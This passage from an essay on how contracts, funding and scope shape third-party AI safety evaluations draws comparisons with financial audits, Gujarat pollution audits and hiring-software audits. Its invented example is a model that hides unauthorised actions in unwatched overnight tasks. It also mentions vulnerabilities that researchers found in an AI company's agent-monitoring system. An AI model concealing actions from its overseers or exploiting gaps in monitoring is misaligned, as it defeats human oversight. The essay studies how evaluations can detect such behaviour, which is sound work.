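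*A General Philosophy of Helping*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a job that taught Schein to distrust his clients' diagnoses and his own. In 1965 the executives of a young technology company asked him to help them communicate better. They shouted, interrupted and blamed one another in meetings. Schein pointed this out for months, and they thanked him and carried on as before. He eventually realised that they were fighting over which technologies to bet on, in an industry where nobody knew what would work. When he began writing down ideas that were getting lost in the arguments, they told him he was finally helping.

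Schein concluded that clients often know something is wrong without knowing what, so a consultant should begin by asking questions. Before anyone drafts a purpose clause, an evaluator could likewise ask why the developer wants the test, which decision depends on it, and what the developer would do if the result were bad. Suppose the developer in the invented example answers that business customers keep asking whether the model is safe. If those customers mostly worry about an agent deleting their files, a test of refusals would not help the developer sell to them. The evaluator's question about unauthorised actions would then suit both sides.

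Schein arrived with a theory of how good teams behave, but the company was thriving while breaking most of his rules. An evaluator with a favourite test for deception may be just as quick to see deception because it knows how to measure it.

However, Schein assumes that clients have "constructive intent", and advises consultants to stay away if they cannot accept a client's goals. A developer may already know that it wants a reassuring paragraph for its system card. Schein's clients also keep ownership of the problem and work out the solution with the consultant. An evaluator can work with the developer on the diagnosis, but it has to reach the verdict alone because customers and the public will also rely on that verdict.

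### What an auditor's engagement letter contains

Financial auditors check a company's accounts for people outside the company, so their terms are a closer model. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210* (2026), the Irish regulator's version of the international rules on those terms, requires an auditor to get management to acknowledge three duties before accepting an audit. Management must hand over all the relevant information it knows of, supply anything further the auditor requests for the audit, and give unrestricted access to staff from whom the auditor needs evidence. Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI would not satisfy the third duty, because Apollo may talk openly only with pre-approved employees there.

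The two sides then sign an engagement letter. It sets out the objective and scope of the audit, each side's responsibilities, the accounting framework, and the expected form of the report. It must also state that the report may differ from that form. AI evaluators could use this warning unchanged, so that clients know from the outset that paying for an evaluation does not guarantee a particular conclusion.

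Auditors must not agree to weaker terms later without a reasonable justification. If management insists on a change the auditor cannot accept and blocks the original audit, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows. The auditor must also determine whether it has to tell anyone else, such as the owners or a regulator.

The standard also covers restrictions that management proposes at the start. If the auditor believes a restriction would prevent it from giving any opinion, it must not accept the work as an audit unless the law requires it to. It can still do more limited work that isn't called an audit. Transluce voluntarily did something similar when it wrote that its access at OpenAI was not "employee-like".

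### When the client restricts the work

Sometimes the restriction appears only after the audit has begun. Under *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, an auditor who expects the restriction to affect its opinion must first ask management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the auditor still can't get it, the response depends on whether the possible effect of the missing evidence is "material" (large enough to matter to readers) and whether it is "pervasive" (able to undermine the accounts as a whole).

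| What the auditor concludes | What it does | A comparable statement in the invented engagement |
|---|---|---|
| One part of the accounts is wrong, or may be | Gives a qualified opinion: the accounts are sound "except for" that part | "We found no concealed actions, but could not test tasks that involve email." |
| The accounts are wrong in a pervasive way | Gives an adverse opinion | "The Developer's claim that the Model does not hide its actions is false." |
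| Missing evidence could hide a pervasive error | Withdraws or, if it cannot, disclaims an opinion | "We could not read the action logs, so we express no view on concealment." |

The auditor must explain in the report why it could not get the evidence. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole must not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because that would contradict the disclaimer.

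Apollo Research's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 resembled an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, although the cause was a lack of time. Its work at OpenAI is closer to a restricted audit. A duty like an auditor's would require Apollo to ask OpenAI for the evidence on internal use, raise any refusal with the board's Safety and Security Committee, and look for the answer elsewhere, perhaps in monitoring records. If none of this worked, Apollo would have to state publicly that it had no opinion on whether models had attempted subversion during internal use.

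Apollo can already do most of this by choice. A duty would help because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to leave a restriction unchallenged. If all evaluators had the same duty, a developer would also gain nothing by looking for a more lenient one.

The duty to withdraw transfers less well. Companies that must have an audit need to find another auditor if the first one leaves. A developer whose evaluator leaves can usually release its model with no evaluation at all, and readers may never hear why. A public disclaimer would tell them more. The invented agreement could include this:

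> If the Developer restricts work that the Evaluator considers necessary, the Evaluator will ask the Developer in writing to lift the restriction. If the Developer refuses, the Evaluator will tell the board and look for other evidence. If the evidence still missing could change the answer to the main question, the Evaluator will state publicly that it reached no conclusion and explain why.

The parties would still have to decide which gaps are that serious, and auditors have much more help with this than AI evaluators do. Auditors compare accounts with a recognised framework, and according to IAASA's standard, they would have no suitable criteria without one. Irish company law also backs their requests for information. AI evaluators mostly have neither a recognised framework nor legal backing, and there is no accepted rule for how many concealed actions are too many. *Frontier AI Auditing*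 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for AI assessment as nascent and the contracts as confidential and ad hoc.

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tasks, finds no concealed action in 240 of them, and cannot get the logs of the other 60. If a computer fault destroyed those logs at random, the 240 clean runs still support an upper bound of about 1.25 per cent on the rate of concealed actions. If the developer chose which logs to withhold, all 60 runs could contain concealed actions, which would be 20 per cent of the total. The evaluator could reasonably qualify its opinion in the first case and disclaim an opinion in the second.

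### The Gujarat experiment

Professional duties do not remove the incentive to please whoever pays. The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company pays comes from pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed new certification every two years and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

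Almost nobody trusted the audit reports. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out in full. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 for the new system, which made four changes:

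- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the study, engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the pollution coming out of the chimneys and drains.

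Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59 per cent did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

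3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015. The experiment cannot show whether those two changes would have been enough, because the plants received all four changes together. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit.

In Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*, Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, said the main lesson was to stop competition among auditors from lowering standards. That lesson is easier to accept for AI than the full design. Evaluators specialise, so random assignment could send a biosecurity group to study deception, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on assessing frontier AI safety. An independent body that chose among qualified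 evaluators would keep most of the benefit, provided developers had to accept its choice.

Repeat checks are more practical, at least for some work. In the invented engagement, a second team could reread a random 60 of the 300 transcripts. If the evaluator had misjudged 15 of the 300, the second team would have about a 97 per cent chance of rereading at least one of those 15. At 20 minutes per transcript, the check would take 20 hours. METR's judgement of how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic would be much harder to repeat, because it rests on interviews and private data.

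The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or power to almost 10 per cent of plants in the year before the study, so plant owners had good reason to fear an honest report. Better reports on AI models would change developers' behaviour much less if nobody acted on them.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

In Gujarat, many of the false readings were probably deliberate. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Max Bazerman and colleagues argued that deliberate collusion explains very few failed audits of company accounts. They argued that auditors who depend on a client come to interpret the evidence in the client's favour without noticing. Because this bias affects their judgement before they write anything down, threats and appeals to honesty do little to prevent it.

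Some of this research draws on experiments in which people took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident, read the case file, and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted substantially more than defendants. Paying people for accurate predictions did not measurably reduce this bias, and neither did having them write an essay for the other side. After the researchers explained the bias, participants expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank a good deal only when people read the file before they learned which side they were on.

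Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 professional auditors on five ambiguous accounting cases. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the second group 21 per cent. The gap is modest, but it came from one sentence about an imaginary client. The auditors had also just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have alerted them to the risk of bias.

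A second experiment, with members of the public, separated the effect of an adviser's role from the effect of pay. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a company and privately estimated its value, earning a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Estimates did not differ significantly according to whether advisers received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

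This suggests that an evaluator could refuse all payment and still favour a developer it felt it was working for. But only 56 advisers took part, across six conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Every adviser also had a client to serve, so the results provide little evidence about evaluators that think of the public as their client.

Auditors in Gujarat became more truthful once their incentives changed. This probably doesn't contradict Bazerman's argument, because the two concern different kinds of evidence. Another engineer can check a pollution reading, so an auditor who reports a false one usually knows it. The lawsuit and the accounting cases had no clear answer. Much of AI evaluation is like them, such as deciding whether a model's odd remark shows an intention to deceive. Independent payment should help against deliberate misreporting, but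 evaluators also need protection from their own bias in reading ambiguous evidence.

In the lawsuit experiments, people judged more fairly when they saw the evidence before they had a side. This suggests that evaluators could protect their judgment with little effort. An evaluator could write its definitions of concealment before it sees any results. It could also remove the developer's name from transcripts and mix them with transcripts from other companies' models before its staff score them. Removing names would not always work, since staff may recognize a model by its style, and a team embedded in a developer's office knows which developer it is evaluating.

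### Who pays AI evaluators?

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most AI assessment organisations today. The fees OpenAI pays evaluators do not depend on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to report favourable ones. But OpenAI still chooses whom to hire next time, as industrial plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.

METR refuses fees, which removes one reason to doubt its motives. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Those tokens are worth a lot of money. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, were worth $400,000. A developer that withdrew its tokens could disrupt more than one evaluation.

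*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something closer to Gujarat's central pool. Leading companies would each pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

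If a person-day costs $2,000, the invented evaluator's 120 person-days cost $240,000. Computing adds another $400,000, so one engagement costs $640,000, and even the smallest of these contributions, $10 million, would pay for about 15 engagements. Since computing is the larger expense, a fund that covered only salaries would leave evaluators dependent on free credits from developers.

| Who pays | What the arrangement improves | What the evaluator still depends on |
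|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a fixed fee | No reward for a good result | The developer's choice of whom to hire next |
| Donors, with free tokens from developers | No fee from the developer | Access, tokens and the donors' priorities |
| A pooled fund | The developer no longer chooses the evaluator | Access, and companies' willingness to keep paying |
| Insurers | The payer wants an accurate estimate of risk | Access, and the insurers' interest in a given risk |
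| A government | The payer answers to the public | Political support and, without a legal power, access |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because insurers and regulators want accurate assessments more than satisfied clients. This is less true of insurers when damage could exceed their coverage. A company that has insured a developer for $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst disasters. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model and call for more research, which is fair because there is little evidence from outside Gujarat.

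A pooled fund seems the most promising of these for now, but it would not by itself give evaluators access. Gujarat's plants had to admit the auditor they were assigned, whereas an AI developer could pay into the fund and still turn the evaluator away. Companies would have to promise access as well as money. Rotating evaluators would not replace that promise, and Gujarat's old system had also required rotation.

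The evaluator in the invented engagement cannot wait for a fund. It could ask the developer to pay the whole fee and provide the computing credits before testing starts, with no refund if the findings are unwelcome. If the developer will not pay everything in advance, it could pay in instalments on fixed dates, so that no payment depends on its approval of the report. The evaluator could also promise to take no other paid work from the developer for a year after publication, but an organisation of six people would need other clients or donors before it could afford to do so.

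## How can the terms decide the result in advance?

An evaluator that has been paid in full in advance and expects no further work can still agree to terms that make it almost certain to find nothing wrong. Scope capture occurs when the evaluated party's influence over the terms of an evaluation makes unwelcome findings unlikely. A developer may use this influence deliberately, but it can have the same effect when everyone involved is trying to be reasonable.

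The phrase is a working label, since auditors don't seem to have an established term for the problem. Their guidance deals mostly with more drastic limits. For example, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4042 Audit Scope and Approach* includes a rule for when a client's restrictions would prevent the auditor from giving a conclusion. A captured evaluation usually produces a conclusion, often a correct one, but about a question whose answer was unlikely to embarrass anyone.

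Scope creep is nearly the opposite of scope capture, since it adds work. The two can occur together if a developer keeps adding small requests until the evaluator has no time left for its main question. Regulatory capture happens when an agency with legal powers comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can last for decades and affect everything the agency does, whereas scope capture can affect a single contract signed by an otherwise independent evaluator.

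A lack of resources is harder to distinguish from scope capture, because readers see the same short test either way. It helps to ask whether the developer would have agreed if the evaluator had offered to do the missing work for free. If so, the obstacle was money or staff. Otherwise, more funding for evaluators would not have helped.

### Six routes to a reassuring result

The terms can decide the result most directly by excluding the risky system. Suppose the model in the invented engagement works in two settings, one where an employee watches it and one where it runs alone overnight. It hides an unauthorised action in 2 per cent of overnight tasks and never when someone is watching. The evaluator would find about six cases in 300 overnight tasks and none in 300 watched ones. The developer may have excluded the overnight setting only because engineers were still working on it, but customers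 who later use that setting can't rely on the clean result.

The parties can also swap a hard question for an easier one. For example, they might start by asking whether customers can safely let the model run unattended. Nobody knows how to measure that, so someone proposes a test that already exists, such as a standard set of harmful requests. The evaluator runs the test properly and finds that the model refuses 99 per cent of the requests. The developer reports the figure in the safety section of its system card, and readers take it as an answer to the original question.

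An evaluator with too little access cannot reliably answer a hard question, even if the agreement leaves it in scope. If a model hides an action in 1 per cent of tasks, an evaluator with complete logs has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case in 300 tasks. If the evaluator sees only the model's own summaries, and so recognises one hidden action in five, the chance drops to 45 per cent, and more than half of such evaluations would find nothing to report.

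A test can come too late to affect the launch. Once a developer has announced a date and promised the model to customers, a finding two days before the launch has to be very serious to stop the launch. Engineers naturally want outsiders to test something close to the finished product, and that alone can push the test to the end of the schedule.

When an evaluator holds back criticism on its own, the contract doesn't show it. Suppose an evaluator hopes for five more engagements with a developer and thinks one harsh sentence would raise the chance of losing them all by 10 percentage points. Keeping the sentence would mean losing half an engagement on average, and no one would notice if the evaluator softened it. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own guidelines on independence cannot remove this pressure. In the paper's satirical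 example, an evaluator worries that he will never be invited back and writes a favourable report.

Even a well-designed evaluation can mislead if the developer describes it too broadly. For example, an evaluator might test one version of a model in one setting, and the developer might then announce that independent experts have found its models safe.

Several mild limits can have a large combined effect. Suppose a serious problem has a 60 per cent chance of falling within the agreed scope, the evaluator has a 60 per cent chance of noticing it, and the finding has a 60 per cent chance of arriving early enough to affect the launch. If these chances are independent, the problem has only about a 22 per cent chance of affecting the launch (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A different person may have proposed each limit, each for a decent reason. An inflated announcement is the most likely of these routes to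 involve bad faith, but even then its writer may never have read the evaluator's list of limits.

### HireVue and the word "representative"

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants. In spring 2020 the consultancy ORCAA audited one use of it, for people applying for their first jobs. The software analysed recorded interview answers and the results of psychological games, then scored each applicant on eight qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork. The highest-ranked applicants got an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

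According to *AI auditing* (2024), HireVue commissioned ORCAA's audit of its software and defined the scope. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes what that scope left out. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular employers, which might predict an applicant's sales figures or how long they will stay. It also checked validity only as far as fairness required. It asked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which is an easier question than whether high scorers do the job well.

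ORCAA's access was also limited. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA based its audit on documents and conversations, and did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. ORCAA took HireVue's word for which repairs the company had made.

The audit was still of some use. HireVue's software sent about 5 per cent of videos to a human for scoring because they contained too little speech. Analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mostly because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. This does not show that the new scores were fair, but without an auditor HireVue might never have checked whether the rate differed between groups.

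HireVue's public claims about the audit were the worst part. ORCAA had written that the use it audited was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, but HireVue (2021) announced that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case". ORCAA's main finding began "The assessments work as advertised", referring to the ones it had audited. HireVue replaced "The" with "[HireVue]" when it quoted this, which made the finding sound as if it covered everything the company sold.

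ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, so there is little sign that the company chose an easy one. *Industry leadership*, HireVue's blog post on the audit, describes the case as complex and challenging, but also as representative. Brookings concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, and criticised the company for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement, which readers had to sign before they could check the announcement against the report.

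### Pymetrics and the agreed measure of fairness

Pymetrics, another hiring company, let researchers from Northeastern University audit its software in the same year. Its models compared applicants' results in a set of games with those of an employer's successful staff. The researchers checked whether the code followed the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a hiring test looks discriminatory if one group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the highest-passing group. They also tried to make the software produce a biased model that its checks would miss.

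Brookings considered this audit much more thorough than HireVue's. The researchers examined source code and data as well as documents, and looked at seven models, some chosen at random. Pymetrics did not know in advance which tests they would run, and it paid the university before they delivered their findings. Wilson, the professor who led the work, has posted the contract, work plan, budget and lightly redacted final report on a public web page, *Algorithm Audits*. The contract reserved the auditors' right to publish.

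*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) nevertheless treats it as a key example of conflicted research. Pymetrics paid for the work and defined its scope, and four of the resulting paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

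The published contract answers part of this criticism, because the auditors could have reported a bad result on their own. It doesn't answer the complaint about scope. The auditors had agreed to accept the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness and to leave out combinations of race and sex. An invented example shows how much that can hide. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Both |
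|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 | 50 | 110 of 200 |
| Black applicants | 50 | 40 | 90 of 200 |
| All applicants | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Women pass at 82 per cent of the men's rate (90/110), and Black applicants pass at 82 per cent of the white applicants' rate, so the software satisfies the rule for both sex and race. But Black women pass at only 67 per cent of the white men's rate (40/60). An auditor who isn't allowed to examine combinations of sex and race will correctly report that the software passed.

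Pymetrics appears to have wanted this exclusion for legal reasons rather than to hide something. It was interested in examining combined groups, but US regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to benefit those groups might have led to a legal dispute. The researchers also left out whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, acknowledging that as computer scientists they lacked the expertise to judge. So neither of these two prominent audits of hiring software examined whether the software picked good employees.

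### Meta and "independence by permission"

In 2020 Meta began a project with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years as its official rapporteur, attending about 350 online meetings and conducting 41 interviews. He published his verdict, "Independence by Permission", in *Science* in 2023 and explained it to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

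The academics took no money from Meta, though Meta paid for the study. They had the final say on the research design, the analysis and the wording of the papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims that they had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner considered the work rigorous and trustworthy but did not think other companies and researchers should copy the arrangement.

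Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it ruled out experiments with newly invented features. The academics could therefore test the effect of showing people posts in chronological order, which Facebook could already do, but not whether a redesigned feed would do less harm, which might have been more useful to know. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* quotes Wagner's judgement that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

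The academics also never held the raw data. Meta refused one team's request for individual data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team was already using a different kind of network data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Wagner could not tell whether this case was reticence or a misunderstanding. An AI evaluator can have the same problem if it asks for "incident reports" at a company that files them under another name, so it should first ask what records exist.

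Timing also favoured Meta, perhaps by accident. Its researchers recommended first finishing the experiments they thought least likely to show large effects. The academics had good reasons to agree, because these experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most attractive to leading journals. The first four papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, while at least 13 others remained unpublished. The experiments also ran for about three months around an election, when Wagner thought a fall in polarisation was least likely.

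The results came too late to have much chance of changing the platforms before the 2024 election, partly because Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication. Such a safeguard against interference can also keep a company from acting on what researchers find. AI evaluators usually want a developer to hear about a serious problem at once, so they would need a different rule.

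Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, interpreted the first papers broadly. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* quotes his claim that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation or have meaningful effects on key political attitudes. Wagner replied that nobody serious had blamed social media alone, and that some of Clegg's claims went beyond these papers and the wider research. *Science* also objected. The academics had persuaded Meta not to publish the statement before the papers came out, but they could not control its content.

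### METR's account of its own restraint

Outsiders can rarely observe an evaluator holding back, but METR described doing so for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its offer of a silent exit and smaller decisions too. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

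Any careful author cuts claims that are weak and beside the point, but METR's cuts could skew its report if it didn't apply the same rule to flattering claims. Suppose a draft contains ten minor remarks in a company's favour and ten against it, all equally well supported. If the evaluator removes four of the critical remarks to avoid conflict with the company, readers see ten favourable remarks and six critical ones, all of them true. METR didn't describe a matching rule for flattering claims, though it may have applied one.

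The high bar for contesting redactions could lead companies to request more of them in later evaluations, once they learn how rarely an evaluator objects.

METR stood by its conclusions and asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public in future assessments. METR deserves credit for its candour, since nobody could have forced the admission. Readers can now allow for some leniency, but they cannot correct for it without knowing which claims METR dropped.

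### Is METR a check on Anthropic?

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and cited bank supervision as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that METR could not do that job because it is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

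Gyges bases the premise about independence on METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants face much stricter rules about personal relationships with the people they audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under such rules.

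METR's best reply is its record of publishing findings unfavorable to companies. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on a March version of the report, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In May, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

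METR also published two versions of its May review, which made it difficult for Anthropic to fix its report unnoticed after METR had seen it. The original covered Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the update took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the original to readers and listed the differences between the two versions in an appendix.

This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access, because Anthropic expanded that access five months later. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a more damaging finding. METR still accepted in May that the risk was low, and nobody knows how either organisation would behave if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model. Published criticism also can't show what METR left out. Gyges's premise therefore seems partly right. METR could address some of it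 by keeping staff with close personal ties to a company off that company's assessments, and saying so in each report.

Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team fits that standard awkwardly, because it works on Anthropic's hardware and in space that Anthropic supplies.

Whether the premise about staffing holds depends on the task. Six people cannot supervise everything a leading AI company does, but they can investigate one well-chosen question, as METR did with research speed in the autumn. The premise about authority is the hardest to answer because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, is at Anthropic by invitation. It can influence the company through what it publishes, but only while Anthropic gives it access.

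If a "meaningful check" means a body that can make Anthropic change course, Gyges is right about METR. METR does not seem to have disagreed about its early work, since in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it denied intending to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. If the phrase means a source of evidence that Anthropic does not fully control, METR has become one.

Gyges adds that the proposal is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. None of the three premises establishes that motive, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have kept METR out. The comparison with banks is still dangerous, because legislators who mistook an invited evaluator for the equivalent of a bank examiner might see less need for an actual examiner.

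### When a narrow scope is the right choice

An exclusion is not always a sign of capture, because a narrower evaluation can establish more about each setting it covers, even if a broader one sounds more impressive. An evaluator that runs 300 tasks in a single setting and finds no concealed actions can put their rate there below about 1 per cent. If it spreads those tasks evenly over ten settings and again finds none, it can only put the rate in each below about 10 per cent.

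Narrow questions also have answers that people can check. The Northeastern researchers could compare Pymetrics' code with a published rule because the company had written down what the code was supposed to do. If they had asked whether the software was fair in general, they would first have had to settle a dispute about what fairness means. A company that would refuse an open-ended inquiry may also accept a limited one, which can still reveal problems like HireVue's problem with short answers.

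The strength of this defence depends on how the parties chose the narrow question. Suppose a developer has 20 products, 4 of which have a serious flaw, and the evaluator can test only 5. If the evaluator picks them at random, it has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one flawed product. If the developer picks them and knowingly avoids the flawed ones, the chance is zero, although the evaluator does the same amount of work. Brookings suggests sampling a company's models at random, perhaps separately within each type. An evaluator may have good reasons to choose differently, but it should then explain how it chose.

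### Signs that a reader can check

Readers seldom see the negotiations, but an evaluator can let them reconstruct the important choices by listing what the parties left out, who proposed it and why. In the invented engagement, the list might look like this:

| Left out | Proposed by | Reason given | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight tasks with nobody watching | Developer | The feature is unfinished | Whether the model hides actions when it works alone |
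| Tasks that use email | Developer | Customers' personal data | Whether the model conceals messages it has sent |
| Further training of the model | Evaluator | Ten days is too short | What the model might do after such training |
| Requests for help with weapons | Evaluator | No expertise in biology | How well the model resists misuse |

The evaluator's own exclusions reflect its limits and give little reason for suspicion. The developer's reason for excluding email is plausible, but the evaluator could have used invented messages, so a reader may wonder why it didn't. The overnight exclusion matters most. It removes the setting in which concealment seems most likely, and the reason for it will no longer apply once the developer finishes the feature and starts selling it.

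A list of refused requests is useful for similar reasons, as long as readers can tell what an empty one means. If a report mentions no refusals, the developer may have granted every request or may have forbidden the evaluator to discuss refusals. If the developer refused nothing, the evaluator should say so explicitly.

Readers can compare the date the evaluator delivered its findings with the date the developer announced the launch, which is easy and often revealing. They can also look for a statement of who paid and for a signed contract, which Wilson published but most AI evaluators so far have not. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. This payment is a conflict of interest, but readers know about it.

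The quickest check is to compare the company's announcement with the evaluator's report. In HireVue's case, anyone with both documents could have found the contradiction in a minute by searching for the word "representative". These signs help readers decide how much a clean result should reassure them. They don't show whether a model is dangerous, since a developer with a safe model may insist on bad terms out of caution or habit.

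The evaluator in the invented engagement could also ask for some control over how the developer describes its work:

> If the Developer mentions the evaluation publicly, it will state what the parties left out and link to the full report. It will not present the result as covering any model, version or setting that the Evaluator did not test. If the Evaluator considers a description misleading, it may publish a correction, and the Developer will add that correction to its announcement within two working days.

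The developer may dislike giving an outsider space in its announcement, but it can avoid doing so by showing the evaluator the text first, which would take about an hour. A correction published only on the evaluator's website would reach few of the people who read the original claim.

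## What do standards, codes and laws fix in advance?

The evaluator in the invented engagement has now proposed eight clauses, and the developer can refuse any of them. Suppose each takes half a day to negotiate. If a standard that both sides accept had already settled five of them, the six-person team would gain two and a half days for testing, or 15 person-days on top of the 60 it already has.

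Fixed terms also make awkward requests routine. An evaluator that is alone in asking for the right to disclose an early exit may seem to expect a quarrel, but nobody takes offence at a clause that appears in every contract. The risk is that developers will refuse to offer more than the minimum. A voluntary standard also can't make a developer accept evaluation in the first place. Someone with power over the developer, such as a legislature or a very large customer, has to require it.

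### AEF-1 and the evaluators' open letter

AEF-1 is an attempt by evaluators to write their own standard. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI independently, and sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency. The Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites only evaluators as early adopters. Transluce adopted AEF-1 for a mental health evaluation, METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio in its principles.

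An evaluator that adopts a standard can tell developers that it won't accept worse terms. This helps only if developers accept the standard too. Four developers took part in METR's pilot, but the pilot let companies leave without any announcement. Readers who see AEF-1 mentioned in a report should still check the terms of that engagement.

More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluations:

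1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company brings in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the board promptly and without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
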